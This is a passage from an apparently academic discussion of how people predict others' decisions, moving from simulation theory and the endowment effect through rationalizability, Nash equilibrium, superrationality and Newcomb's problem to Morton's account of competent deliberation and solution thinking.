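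They also cite a study that avoids both problems. Loewenstein and Adler showed a class of students a mug with the university's logo on it. About half the class imagined owning the mug and marked whether they would keep it or trade it for each of 40 amounts from 25 cents to $10. Then everyone received a mug and made the same choices for real. In one group, students predicted that they would trade the mug for $3.73 on average, but once they had it, they wanted $5.40. Students who had made no prediction wanted $6.46.

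This is the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you own it. The students were predicting their own choices a few minutes ahead, with the mug in front of them, so their error cannot be explained by a difference between their minds and the mind they were predicting. If off-line simulation were a complete account of how people predict decisions, they should have done much better.

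### Rational steps and other causes

Simulation theorists could try to explain these errors by interference. In a 1996 paper, Heal described several ways a predictor's other beliefs or mood could spoil a simulation. Omar might start from a false belief about what Ruth's religion forbids. He might be furious about something else and reason badly. Or he might reach the right answer and then drop it because a mutual friend is sure Ruth will accept. Stich and Nichols accepted all of this and withdrew their claim that false beliefs can never affect a simulation. But nobody had suggested a belief or mood that would explain the errors about tickets and mugs, and Heal agreed that interference was probably not the cause.

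She proposed instead that simulation can be expected to work only when one thought leads to another by a rational or intelligible link. Omar can follow Ruth from "my father needs me" to "I should stay" because the first thought is a reason for the second. Owning a mug does not make it better, so the owner's extra attachment to it has a cause but no reason of this kind. Someone who only imagines owning the mug cannot reason their way to that attachment, and will miss the effect.

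Heal's notion of rationality was looser than the standard of logic and probability theory. It included the ordinary short cuts and habits of thought that people rely on when they think quickly and under pressure.

Stich and Nichols replied that this makes the restriction empty, because Heal never explained which departures from strict rationality are acceptable. They compared cases that people predict well with cases that they predict badly:

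- Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a car to the airport and arrive 30 minutes late for their flights. Mr Crane's flight left on time, but Mr Tees's was delayed and left only five minutes ago. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, 96% of people said that Mr Tees would be more upset. Stich and Nichols suspect that this is correct, although both men have missed their flights and neither could have done anything about it.
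- Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. In informal trials, observers were good at predicting this mistake.
- Experimenters give people false evidence that they are good at telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Many go on believing this after they learn that the evidence was made up. Other people do not expect them to.

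Mr Tees's feelings and the judgement about Linda seem no more rational than asking a high price for a ticket. Stich and Nichols concluded that Heal was calling steps rational or irrational according to whether people could predict them, in which case no experiment could count against her.

They are right that the restriction needs a test that someone could apply before seeing the predictions. One possible test is whether people would offer the cause of their decision as a reason for it. Hardly anyone would say "I picked it myself" to justify asking four times as much for a lottery ticket, so by this test observers should miss the effect. The mug case is less clear, because people do say "it's mine now."

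Stich and Nichols suggested keeping the restriction and dropping the word "rational". On their version, pretend beliefs and desires set off only some of the many mental processes that real ones do, and experiments have to establish which. They admitted that this version can explain errors only after someone has discovered them, and that theory-theory has the same weakness. They proposed studying people whose ability to make decisions is damaged. If these people still predicted other people's decisions normally, that would be evidence that prediction relies on a separate store of information. Predictions that failed in the same ways as their decisions would support simulation.

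In Newcomb's problem, the chooser can see the $1,000, but the predictor only imagines it. If seeing money affects people the way holding a mug does, a predictor may underestimate how often they will take both boxes. The problem otherwise seems well suited to simulation, because the main considerations are few and people argue about them openly.

### Projecting one's own choice

Omar began by replacing his own beliefs and desires with Ruth's. Doing this from scratch for everyone he meets would be exhausting. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues that people mostly keep their own picture of the world and change it only when a prediction fails. He compares this with video compression, which starts each frame as a copy of the previous one and records only the differences.

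Suppose a woman walking towards a puddle steps to one side. You explain this by the puddle, without needing to think about what she believes. If she is looking at her phone and walks straight into the puddle, you explain this by leaving it out of the facts she could act on. To predict what someone with a false belief will do, you also have to add something you think is untrue. For example, if Maxi's chocolate was moved without his knowledge, you predict where he will look by reasoning as if it were still in the blue cupboard.

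People extend their desires to others in the same way. In the earlier chapter *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon asks whether a sprinter will run round a puddle on the track or straight through it. He knows of no general rule, so he weighs his own wish to stay dry against his wish to win. The answer depends on whether the run is practice or a real race.

Goldman's version of simulation theory requires the predictor to observe her own mental state, classify it and infer that the other person is in the same one. Gordon thinks none of these steps is necessary, because the predictor never separated her own facts from the other person's. Simulation therefore takes much less work than the procedure Omar followed. This also explains why people easily overlook differences between themselves and others. Gordon accepts that the method worked best in small groups whose members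 shared most of their beliefs and values, and that predicting people from distant cultures requires many more corrections.

Stich and Nichols describe a similar shortcut within theory-theory. To predict who Stich would think was president if Bill Clinton died, Nichols has to know whether Stich believes that Al Gore is vice president. They have never discussed it, so Nichols assumes that Stich shares his own belief. Both sides therefore expect social projection, the habit of assuming that other people think, want or choose as one does.

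In a prisoner's dilemma, social projection would lead cooperators to expect cooperation and defectors to expect defection. This pattern would not show that either group was good at prediction. Suppose that 60% of players cooperate, that the players are paired at random, and that all of them expect their partner to do what they do. Cooperators are then right 60% of the time and defectors 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy is

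0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

Someone who ignored his own choice and always expected cooperation would be right 60% of the time. The same pattern could also arise without projection, if people first guess what their partner will do and then choose to match it. (Whether a player's own choice is good evidence about her partner's is a separate question.)

Pure projection, in which a predictor assumes that everyone would choose as she would, would be useless in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who one-boxes would always fill the opaque box, and one who two-boxes would always leave it empty, regardless of how the chooser thinks. To do better, the predictor has to correct for differences between herself and the chooser.

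Omar could imagine caring about Ruth's father, but he still weighed reasons in his own way. Now suppose he is a convinced two-boxer and wants to predict Ruth's choice in Newcomb's problem. He imagines having her beliefs and her desire for money, reasons as he always does, and concludes that she will take both boxes. If Ruth is a one-boxer, he will be wrong, even though he was right about all her desires and all her beliefs about the boxes.

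He can correct this by doing the evidential calculation as Ruth would. He doesn't have to accept this method to use it, just as Jack didn't have to believe in kongs. But he needs to know that she uses it, and he can't learn that by working through the problem in his own way.

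## What common knowledge of rationality predicts

Omar could not predict Ruth's choice in Newcomb's problem because he did not know how she reasons. Game theorists usually remove this difficulty by assuming that every player maximizes expected utility, and that this fact, the rules of the game and its payoffs are all common knowledge.

In 1984, the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out how much a player can predict from common knowledge of rationality. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) starts from the premises that players treat one another's choices as uncertain events, and that it is common knowledge that they all maximize expected utility given the probabilities they assign to those events. A choice is rationalizable if a player can make it without contradicting anything she knows under these premises. She needs a belief about the other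 player that makes the choice her best one. Anything she thinks he might do must also be his best choice, given some belief he could have about her, and so on without end.

An easier way to find the rationalizable choices in a two-player game is to remove every strictly dominated option, then do the same in the smaller game that is left, and repeat until no strictly dominated options remain. The options that survive are exactly the rationalizable ones.

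A random mixture of options can also strictly dominate another option. Suppose one option always pays $1, another pays $3 only if it rains, and a third pays $3 only if it stays dry. Neither bet on the weather beats the safe $1 in both cases. But a player who tosses a coin to choose between the bets has an expected payoff of $1.50 whether or not it rains, so the coin toss strictly dominates the safe option.

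The method works because an option is strictly dominated exactly when no belief would make it the best choice. In *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, Tan and Werlang (1988) proved that a player who maximizes expected utility, but knows nothing about whether others do, will choose an option that survives one round. Each extra layer of knowledge about the players' rationality adds one more round. They also proved that choosing any option that survives every round is consistent with common knowledge of rationality, so the assumption rules out only the eliminated options.

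### Four steps to a prediction

Suppose Rowena chooses a row of this table and Colin chooses a column at the same time. Rowena's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **M** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 2, 5 | 0, 3 | 6, 2 |

None of Rowena's options is dominated at the start. U is best if Colin chooses L, M is best if he chooses C, and D is best if he chooses R. She can rule out one of her options only by thinking about his payoffs.

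| Option to cross out | Reason | What the player must know about the other |
|---|---|---|
| R | L pays Colin more than R in every row | Nothing |
| D | Without R, M always pays Rowena more than D | Colin is rational |
| L | Without D, C always pays Colin more than L | Rowena is rational, and she knows that Colin is rational |
| U | If Colin chooses C, M pays Rowena 2 and U pays her 1 | Colin is rational, he knows that Rowena is rational, and he knows that she knows that he is rational |

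The prediction is that Rowena will choose M and Colin will choose C, for a payoff of 2 each. Rowena needs three layers of knowledge to get there and Colin needs two. Common knowledge supplies infinitely many, which is more than any finite game requires. (How many layers real people use is a separate question.)

Both players would prefer U and L, which would give Rowena 4 and Colin 3. But if Colin expected Rowena to choose U, he would choose C to get 4 instead of 3. Rowena can foresee this, so she chooses M. As in the prisoner's dilemma, two players who predict each other correctly end up with an outcome that both like less than another available outcome.

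The later steps are also easier to upset. D is Rowena's best choice only if she thinks there is at least a 3 in 14 chance, or about 21%, that Colin will choose R. That would be a plain mistake on his part, so she can rule out D without being certain that he is rational. Now suppose she has ruled out R and gives probability q to L. Her expected payoffs are:

- U: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q
- M: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

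Rowena should choose U if q is more than one half. Colin has a good reason to choose L if he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that she will choose D. So even if both players are perfectly rational, Rowena may be right to choose U if she suspects that Colin doubts her.

With three or more players, crossing out dominated options can leave choices that are not rationalizable on Bernheim's definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Charles can bet on which of two options Ann will choose and win 3 if he is right, or bet that Ann and Bob will make matching choices and win 2 if he is right. If he is sure that they will match but has no idea which way, the matching bet is worth 2 and a bet on Ann is worth only 1.5. If he thinks their choices are independent, he can always do better by betting on whichever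 option Ann is more likely to choose. Bernheim's definition requires Charles to treat their choices as independent, so it excludes the matching bet, though someone who thinks that Ann and Bob reason alike might well make it.

### Games in which every choice survives

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match and loses a dollar to him if they differ. Neither player has a dominated option, so common knowledge of rationality doesn't rule out either choice for either player.

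Ann can justify showing heads by expecting Bob to show heads. Bob would show heads if he expected Ann to show tails, Ann would show tails if she expected Bob to show tails, and Bob would show tails if he expected Ann to show heads. This reasoning can repeat forever without a contradiction, so all four choices are rationalizable. An onlooker who knows everything about the players' aims, options and rationality can only guess what they will do.

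Unsurprisingly, Ann and Bob are hard to predict when each loses by being predictable. They are also hard to predict in a game called Hi-Lo, where both want to be predictable.

| | Bob chooses High | Bob chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses High | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann thinks Bob will choose High with probability p, High is worth 10p to her and Low is worth 1 − p. She prefers Low only if p is below 1/11, which means she is more than about 91% sure that Bob will choose Low. That belief would be odd, but it is consistent with everything she knows. She might expect Low from Bob because she thinks he expects Low from her, and so on. Common knowledge of rationality does not even rule out that Ann will choose High, Bob will choose Low, and both will get nothing.

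Almost anyone would choose High and expect others to do so too. They must be relying on something besides the knowledge that both players maximize expected utility.

### What Nash equilibrium adds

Economists often make the stronger prediction that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which each player's choice is best given what the others do. M and C form the only equilibrium in Rowena and Colin's game. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. Hi-Lo has three equilibria. Both players can choose High, both can choose Low, or each can choose High with probability 1/11, which leaves the other with no reason to prefer either option.

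In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger described what players have to know to reach an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the simplest case, in which two players each maximize expected utility and know what the other will choose. Each then chooses the best response to the other's choice, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. If the equilibrium involves probabilities, each player has to know what the other believes. With more than two players, the known results also require them to start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's expectations.

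In the two-player case, rationality doesn't have to be common knowledge, because each player can be wrong about the other's reasons as long as they predict the other's choice correctly. Suppose Ann and Bob both choose Low in Hi-Lo, and each is certain that the other will. Ann might still think there is an even chance that Bob is being foolish. For example, she might suspect that he is choosing Low even though he considers her equally likely to choose either option, which would make High worth 5 to him and Low only 0.5.

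Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions assume that the players have already predicted each other correctly, so they are of little use for making a prediction. Bernheim argued that rationality alone doesn't explain where these correct beliefs would come from, and that expecting an equilibrium means making a psychological assumption about the players. He used the economist Thomas Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York without having arranged where. Two locals tend to go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building. But if a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habits, they have no obvious place to go.

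Bernheim also described a game with only one equilibrium, in which each player gets 3. Both players have two other rationalizable options, and if they choose only between these and are equally good at outguessing each other, they get 3.5 on average. A predictor who was sure that such players would choose the equilibrium would be assuming that they hold a belief they have no particular reason to hold.

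### Surprising moves in sequential games

When players take turns, they can see whether earlier predictions were right. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) describes a game called Take-or-Leave, in which a referee puts dollars on a table one at a time. Two players take turns either taking all the money, which ends the game, or leaving it, in which case the referee adds another dollar. Suppose the players are Alan and Fiona, Alan goes first, the referee has four dollars, and neither player gets anything if Fiona leaves all four.

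Game theorists solve such games by backward induction, starting from the last move. Fiona would take $4 at the last move. Alan knows this, so he would take $3 at the move before. Fiona knows that he would, so she would take $2. Alan therefore takes the first dollar, which ends the game. This requires him to know that Fiona knows that he knows that she is rational, which is again much less than common knowledge.

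Suppose Alan leaves the first dollar on the table. Fiona can then take $2, or leave it and get $4 if Alan leaves the money again and nothing if he takes it. She should leave it if she thinks he is more likely than not to leave the money again. But he has just done what she was sure he wouldn't do, so it is unclear what she should expect from him next.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and the economists Philip Reny and Ken Binmore argued that common knowledge of rationality gives Fiona no answer. If she had known less, she could have found an innocent explanation for Alan's move, such as that he did not realize how much she knew about him, and still expected him to take the $3. With full common knowledge she cannot explain it this way, because his move contradicts something she thought they both knew. She might decide that he is irrational, or that he is inviting her to cooperate, and might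 leave the money herself. If Alan can foresee that, he may have had a good reason to leave the first dollar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bicchieri concluded that players may depart from backward induction if they have either too few layers of knowledge or too many.

Aumann replied in 1995 by proving that common knowledge of rationality does lead to backward induction. In his models, the players have a plan for every point in the game, including points they know they will never reach, and each plan is rational given what they know at the beginning. Fiona's beliefs do not change when Alan surprises her. Other theorists reach the same result by assuming common knowledge of *future* rationality. Under this assumption, Fiona disregards Alan's first move, expects him to be rational from then on, and takes the $2.

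Both sides' logic is sound, but they disagree about how Fiona should revise her beliefs when Alan surprises her, and common knowledge of rationality does not settle that. It seems reasonable to dismiss one strange move as a slip. But if the referee had a hundred dollars and Alan had already left the money twenty times, it would be rash to assume that he was about to start taking it. Newcomb's predictor does not have this problem because it makes its prediction before the agent acts.

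### The superrational argument for cooperation

The predictions so far assume that a rational player treats the other's choice as independent of her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument against choosing dominated options depends on this assumption. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure that her psychological twin will match her choice can expect a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting.

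In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players have reason to expect this match simply because they are both rational. He called this way of thinking superrationality. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, quotes the main passage and sets out the method. Suppose that joint cooperation pays 2 each and joint defection pays 1 each, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The argument then goes like this:

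1. Reasoning dictates one answer to the question of what to do in this game.
2. The two players are in identical positions, so it dictates the same answer to both.
3. Both players are ideal reasoners, so both will find this answer and act on it.
4. Therefore either both will cooperate or both will defect.
5. Both players do better if both cooperate.
6. Therefore the answer that reasoning dictates is to cooperate.

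The first premise is stronger than it looks. In Hi-Lo it leads to High, which seems right. But in matching pennies, if a player could work out the one right answer, her opponent could work it out too and use it to beat her. Most game theorists still accept the first four steps for the prisoner's dilemma, since they also think that there is one right answer and that both players will find it, but they think that answer is to defect.

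Binmore calls the final step the fallacy of the twins. Two rational players in identical positions will make the same choice, but to find out which choice is rational, a player has to compare what she would get from each one, including the one a rational player would not make. If cooperation were rational, the other player would cooperate, and she could get 3 by defecting instead of 2 by cooperating, so cooperation cannot be rational. If defection is rational, the other player will defect, and she would get 0 by cooperating instead of 1 by defecting, so she has no reason to switch. Step 4 describes what will happen once both players have reasoned correctly, but it does not rule out the other two outcomes while they are still deciding.

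Fourny would reply that this assumes the other player's choice stays fixed while a player considers changing her own. A superrational player thinks that if she reached a different conclusion, the other would have reached it too, because both apply the same logic to the same facts. Binmore takes "if I defected" to mean that one player departs from the shared reasoning alone, while Hofstadter takes it to mean that the shared reasoning recommends something different. Both readings are possible, but Hofstadter needs more than symmetry and common knowledge of rationality to show that his is the one that matters, because Binmore accepts both assumptions and still defects.

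Hofstadter's method applies only when the players are in identical positions. Fourny extends it to other games by assuming that each player would have predicted the other correctly whatever they chose. He rules out every outcome that gives a player less than she could have guaranteed herself, then works out what the players could guarantee among the outcomes that are left, and repeats this. In Rowena and Colin's game, it takes three rounds:

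1. Rowena can guarantee herself 1 by choosing M, and Colin can guarantee himself 2 by choosing C. This rules out (U, R), (M, L), (M, R) and (D, C), each of which gives one of them less.
2. Among the five remaining outcomes, Rowena can be sure of 2 by choosing M or D, and Colin can be sure of 3 by choosing L. This rules out (U, C), (M, C) and (D, R).
3. Only (U, L) and (D, L) are left. Rowena gets 4 from U and 2 from D, so (U, L) is the solution.

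Fourny's definition excludes games in which a player is indifferent between two outcomes. Rowena and Colin are sometimes indifferent, but breaking their ties with tiny changes to the payoffs gives the same answer. Fourny proves that no other outcome is better for both players than the one his method selects, although in some games it selects none.

The payoffs are the same in both cases, and the players' rationality is common knowledge. The players choose M and C if it is also common knowledge that they treat each other's choices as fixed, but they choose U and L, which both prefer, if it is common knowledge that they reason in Fourny's way.

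### One-boxer and two-boxer rationality

Fourny and colleagues draw the same distinction for games in which players take turns, and name the two kinds of rationality after the two choices in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer-rational player treats everything that has already happened as fixed when she chooses. A one-boxer-rational player assumes that if she were to choose differently, anyone who had predicted her choice would have predicted the different one. Both maximize their utility, and neither believes she can cause a change in the past.

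If the agent and the predictor in Newcomb's problem have common knowledge that the agent is two-boxer rational, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If they have common knowledge that the agent is one-boxer rational, the predictor leaves the opaque box with $1 million in it, and the agent takes only that box. The predictor is right in both cases without examining the agent's brain. But if it knows only that the agent is "rational", and not which kind, it cannot predict the choice.

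The predictor has to find out which kind of agent it is facing. Fourny and colleagues mention that one of the most convenient ways is to ask people how many boxes they would take in Newcomb's problem. Asking doesn't help in Newcomb's problem itself, but the answer might help predict what people do in other situations.

Another example is an exchange between Peter and Mary. If Peter refuses to deal, both get 0. If he trusts Mary, she can keep her side of the bargain, and both get 1, or she can cheat, and she gets 2 while he loses 1. If Mary is rational in the two-boxer's sense, she would cheat, so Peter refuses. If she is rational in the one-boxer's sense, she thinks that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and never trusted her. She therefore keeps her word, and Peter can safely deal with her.

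Keeping the bargain requires more of Mary than Newcomb's problem requires of an ordinary one-boxer. The one-boxer chooses without seeing what is in the opaque box, but Mary has already seen that Peter trusted her. Someone who one-boxes because of the evidential calculation would have no reason to keep the bargain in Mary's position, since cheating would no longer be evidence that Peter hadn't trusted her. A predictor who has seen someone take one box should therefore not assume that she is one-boxer rational in the full sense.

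Fourny and colleagues defend one-boxer rationality by pointing out that two events can depend on each other without either causing the other, as the results of measurements on a pair of entangled photons do. But they then treat this kind of statistical dependence as if it showed what *would* have happened had the agent chosen differently. Nozick's example of the inherited disease suggests that it doesn't, since hardly anyone would say that the man would have had a different father if he had chosen a different career. Defenders of one-boxer rationality need a reason to think that Newcomb's problem is different.

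### A predictor who knows only the game

*A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) describes a predictor that relies on common knowledge of the game it and the agent are playing. The predictor has no record of past successes and cannot simulate the agent. The agent is an ordinary maximizer who cares about what her choice causes.

Weber reaches this result by adding one detail to the problem. The agent believes there is some probability p that the predictor will be able to see her choice after she makes it and change the contents of the opaque box to match. The predictor knows p and wants above all for its prediction to be right.

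Let x be the amount that the predictor puts in the box at the start. If the predictor can step in later, it will leave $1,000,000 for a one-boxer and nothing for a two-boxer, so the agent's expected payoffs are:

- One-boxing: (1 − p) × x + p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: (1 − p) × x + $1,000

The term containing x is the same in both lines, so the agent doesn't need to guess what is in the box. She should take one box if p is at least $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or 0.1%. The predictor can do the same calculation, so it fills the box at the start if p is above 0.1% and leaves it empty if p is lower. It is right every time, even if it never gets the chance to change anything. Weber keeps Nozick's rule about random choices, so tossing a coin doesn't help the agent.

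The threshold is almost the same as for Aaronson's chooser, who might be the predictor's copy. In both cases, the agent takes one box because she thinks there is a small chance that her choice will affect what is in it. Nozick's agent has no reason to think this, since the predictor has finished before she chooses. If p is zero, Weber's agent takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and she gets $1,000. Weber therefore shows that a predictor can be perfectly accurate without special powers if it knows the agent's belief and how she reasons from it, but he does not show that one-boxing is rational in the original problem.

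The predictor needs to know quite a lot. If the agent keeps p to herself, Weber's predictor has to offer her terms that lead her to reveal it, which works only if p is above zero and she thinks the predictor may be able to penalize her. Her attitude to risk also matters, because Weber's calculation assumes that she cares only about the average payoff. If she enjoys gambling and p is neither very high nor very low, the predictor may be able to guarantee a correct prediction only by making threats it would not want to carry out.

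Weber compares the agent to a government that sets monetary policy, an example from the philosopher John Broome. The government can expand the money supply or leave it alone, and the effect depends on what the public expected.

| | Public expected no expansion | Public expected expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government does not expand | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| Government expands | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

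Expanding is better for the government in both columns, just as two-boxing is for the player in Newcomb's problem. The public can see this without inside knowledge of the government's plans, so people expect an expansion, and the government gets inflation when it would have preferred no change. To do better, it would have to convince the public that it does not choose this way.

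## What counts as competent deliberation

Weber's predictor knew how the agent would reason, and the public in Broome's example knew how the government would reason. Common knowledge that everyone maximizes expected utility can supply this information, but few people meet that standard, and in Hi-Lo even perfect maximizers are unpredictable. In practice, predictors usually assume that the other person is a competent deliberator. Such a person sees the relevant options and outcomes, reasons about them without serious error, and acts on the conclusion.

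In *Psychology for Cooperators*, the philosopher Adam Morton (2001) describes a game he calls Domcord, because one player chooses by dominance and the other wants to coordinate with him. To illustrate Morton's payoffs, suppose Anita sells jam and Ben sells bread. Each must choose between a Saturday market and a Sunday market without consulting the other. Ben only breaks even on Saturdays. On Sundays he makes $100, or $200 if Anita is there too. Anita makes $200 if she goes to the same market as Ben, and otherwise breaks even.

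| | Ben goes on Saturday | Ben goes on Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Anita goes on Saturday | Anita $200; Ben $0 | Anita $0; Ben $100 |
| Anita goes on Sunday | Anita $0; Ben $0 | Anita $200; Ben $200 |

Sunday is better for Ben whatever Anita does, so she should go on Sunday too. She has to work out his choice before she makes her own, as Cinque worked out Tanya's when he faced a fine. Morton thinks this is why people need a psychology. To choose well, Anita has to think of Ben as someone who chooses for reasons, not only as someone who might turn up at either market.

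### The parts of competence

Now suppose Clara hires out folding tables and has to deliver one to whichever market Anita will attend. Clara thinks the problem through as Anita would and predicts Sunday. She could be wrong for any of these reasons:

| What Clara assumes about Anita | How it could be false | What Anita does |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the relevant options and outcomes | She has not heard about the Sunday market | Goes on Saturday |
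| She understands Ben's aims | She thinks he would give up any profit to keep his Sundays free | Goes on Saturday |
| She reasons without serious error | She notices that either market pays $200 if Ben is there, decides that it makes no difference, and stops thinking | Goes to either |
| She acts on her conclusion | She decides on Sunday, but loads her van on Saturday out of habit | Goes on Saturday |
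| She has no reason to be unpredictable | A rival keeps following her to market, so she tosses a coin | Goes to either |

A competent deliberator needs to see the relevant options, but not every possible one. Morton imagines a driver approaching a junction as the light turns yellow. The driver could stop or rush through, but could also reverse up the road, or get out and dance on the roof of the car. Anyone who considered everything the driver might do would never reach a decision. Morton's *Folk psychology does not exist* gives a similar example, in which someone predicts that a person who likes scenery will take the train into town because it has a better view than the bus. The predictor has already ruled out cycling, hitchhiking and running, probably without noticing.

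An agent can even miss a good option and remain predictable. This is part of a larger game from *Psychology for Cooperators*, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B chooses b1 | B chooses b2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses a1** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **A chooses a2** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B sees both options, he will choose b1, which is better for him whatever A does. A can foresee this, so she chooses a1 and both get 2. But if b1 has never occurred to B, and A knows this, she can safely choose a2, and both get 3. She predicts him correctly in both cases because she knows which options he is considering.

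Aims can be harder to identify than they are at the market. In *Folk Psychology is not a Predictive Device*, Morton (1996) points out that $10,000 offered as a reward is a different outcome from $10,000 offered as a sign of contempt. A predictor who considers only the money could easily be wrong about whether someone will accept it.

Even someone who reasons well may not act on the conclusion. Morton warns that if a theory calls an act rational although the agent would do better to act otherwise, other people have much less reason to expect that act. This is a particular danger with one-boxers. An agent may sincerely conclude that she should leave the $1,000, but be tempted to take it when she sees it in the transparent box.

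Competent agents sometimes want to be hard to predict. Morton imagines an aunt Florence, who bought a truck that turned out to be faulty and set fire to the salesman's office in response. She had to pay a large fine and got none of her money back. But few people tried to cheat her, because nobody could tell when she would do something like that again. If Florence had planned this reputation, a predictor could know her aims, find no fault in her reasoning, and still not know what she would do next.

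### Competence, utility and character

Anita can deliberate competently without maximizing expected utility. She only has to see that Ben will be there on Sunday and that she wants to be where he is. She doesn't need to assign a number to each outcome or a probability to each of his choices. Morton notes that in many simple games, a two-point scale of "want" and "don't want" is enough to find the best act. He also argues that an agent can't begin with probabilities for what another player will do, because that is what she is trying to work out.

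A reasonable predictor can also be wrong about someone who maximizes expected utility. Suppose a woman wants to leave a building and thinks the front door is the only way out. Morton observes that you can't predict she will use it unless you can rule out, for example, that she thinks opening it will set off a bomb. If she wrongly thinks so, staying inside may maximize her expected utility. But she has misjudged the outcomes, so a predictor has to know about her false belief to predict her choice.

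Competence also differs from similarity of character. Clara's prediction would be just as good if Anita were timid, Ben a gambler and Clara bad-tempered, because their temperaments don't affect which market pays. Character matters more when an agent has strong reasons on both sides, as Ruth did when she weighed a better job against her father's needs. Similarity can also help where competence is missing. For example, a sister with the same habits might correctly predict that Anita would load her van on the wrong day.

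The standard for competence depends on the problem. Anita may be competent at choosing markets but bad at chess. In Domcord, she needs good reason to think Ben is competent, but he doesn't need to know anything about her. Many encounters require mutual competence, meaning that each agent is a competent deliberator and has good reason to think the other is too.

### From best acts back to preferences

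Morton also argues in the opposite direction, from choices to the reasons behind them. Suppose Anita knows nothing about Ben's profits and has never thought about what he wants. She does have an oracle that can tell her the best act for either of them in any situation, real or imagined, without explaining why. It tells her to go on Sunday. She can then work out more:

1. She asks what she should do if Ben could go only on Saturday, and the answer is Saturday. She asks what she should do if he could go only on Sunday, and the answer is Sunday. So her best act depends on his, and she does better at the market he attends.
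2. Ben can in fact go to either market, yet the oracle still gave her a single answer. Something must therefore settle which market he will choose. Since each of them has only two options, Morton infers that one option must be dominant for Ben.
3. That option can't be Saturday, because the oracle would then have told her to go on Saturday. So Ben prefers Sunday whatever she does.

The second step has a gap, because in Hi-Lo an oracle would presumably tell Ann to choose High even though Bob has no dominant option. Anita can close the gap by asking what Ben should do if *she* could go only on Saturday, and then if she could go only on Sunday, since the answer is Sunday in both cases.

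These questions don't reveal everything about Ben. He makes an extra $100 on Sundays when Anita is there, but she won't discover this because it never affects his choice. Morton shows that she could learn more, including some of what each player believes about the other, by asking about games with more options. He concludes that an agent who knew the best act in every possible situation involving another person could deduce all of that person's preferences that bear on those acts.

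Morton thinks this result should trouble philosophers who deny that beliefs and desires exist, since anyone who chooses well among other people would already have what is needed to ascribe them. That seems too strong, because nobody has such an oracle, and a person who did could follow its advice without drawing any of these conclusions. The argument is more convincing as a defence of high-level prediction. Even if the oracle worked by examining nervous systems, as Dennett's Martian might, Anita could still recover Ben's preferences from its answers.

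### Solution thinking

In Domcord, Anita predicts Ben's choice and then makes her own. People often do this in the reverse order, according to Morton (2002), in *The Importance of Being Understood*. In what he calls solution thinking, a person finds the solution to a shared problem first and then infers each person's part in it. Colombo and Guala (2021), in *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, quote his description of the method, which has four steps:

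1. Think of an outcome that the other person would want and would expect you to aim for.
2. Work out what each of you would have to do to bring it about.
3. Do your part.
4. Expect the other person to do theirs.

In Hi-Lo, Ann sees that the best outcome for both her and Bob is the one where they both choose High, so she chooses High and expects Bob to do the same. Common knowledge of rationality can't rule out Low, because each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Solution thinking avoids this circularity because Ann forms her expectation about Bob after she has worked out her own choice.

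Colombo and Guala turn Hi-Lo into a story about a married couple who have to collect their children from nursery and shop for dinner. Ann works near the superstore and Bob works near the nursery. They haven't agreed who will do what, and Ann has left her phone at the office. She goes shopping because that is the easiest way to get both errands done, and she expects to find the children at home. She can decide this without wondering what Bob thinks she thinks.

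Sometimes people create the solution as they go. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Morton's example of two people carrying a table through a narrow doorway, who can turn it left or right as long as both turn it the same way. One starts moving as if to turn right, the other shifts grip to match, and each can now expect the other to continue. The first person had no settled intention for the second to discover beforehand, since the first would probably have gone left if the second had moved that way. Morton accepts that the second person could still be said to have read the first one's intention and predicted from it.

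Solution thinking resembles team reasoning, in which players ask "what should *we* do?" as though the group were a single agent. Pacherie argues in *Solution Thinking and Team Reasoning* that the two methods are even closer than Guala supposed. One difference is that Ann can use solution thinking while still seeing herself and Bob as two people with their own goals.

Colombo and Guala argue that choosing High in this way is fully rational. Their main premise is that a decision-maker should use all the relevant information and ignore everything else. Ann can't settle on a choice in Hi-Lo by reasoning about Bob's beliefs, so they consider his beliefs irrelevant. But if Ann had watched Bob choose Low in ten games running, she should probably choose Low herself, and his beliefs would matter because they affect his choice. So Ann can ignore Bob's beliefs as long as she has good reason to think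 that he is looking for the solution too. This is a modest assumption about his competence, and she can check it against what she knows of him.

Colombo and Guala restrict their method to games with an equilibrium that everyone prefers to every other outcome. This excludes the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Each driver prefers the outcome in which only the other swerves, so neither of these outcomes stands out as the solution. The restriction also excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where Colombo and Guala accept that defection is dominant.

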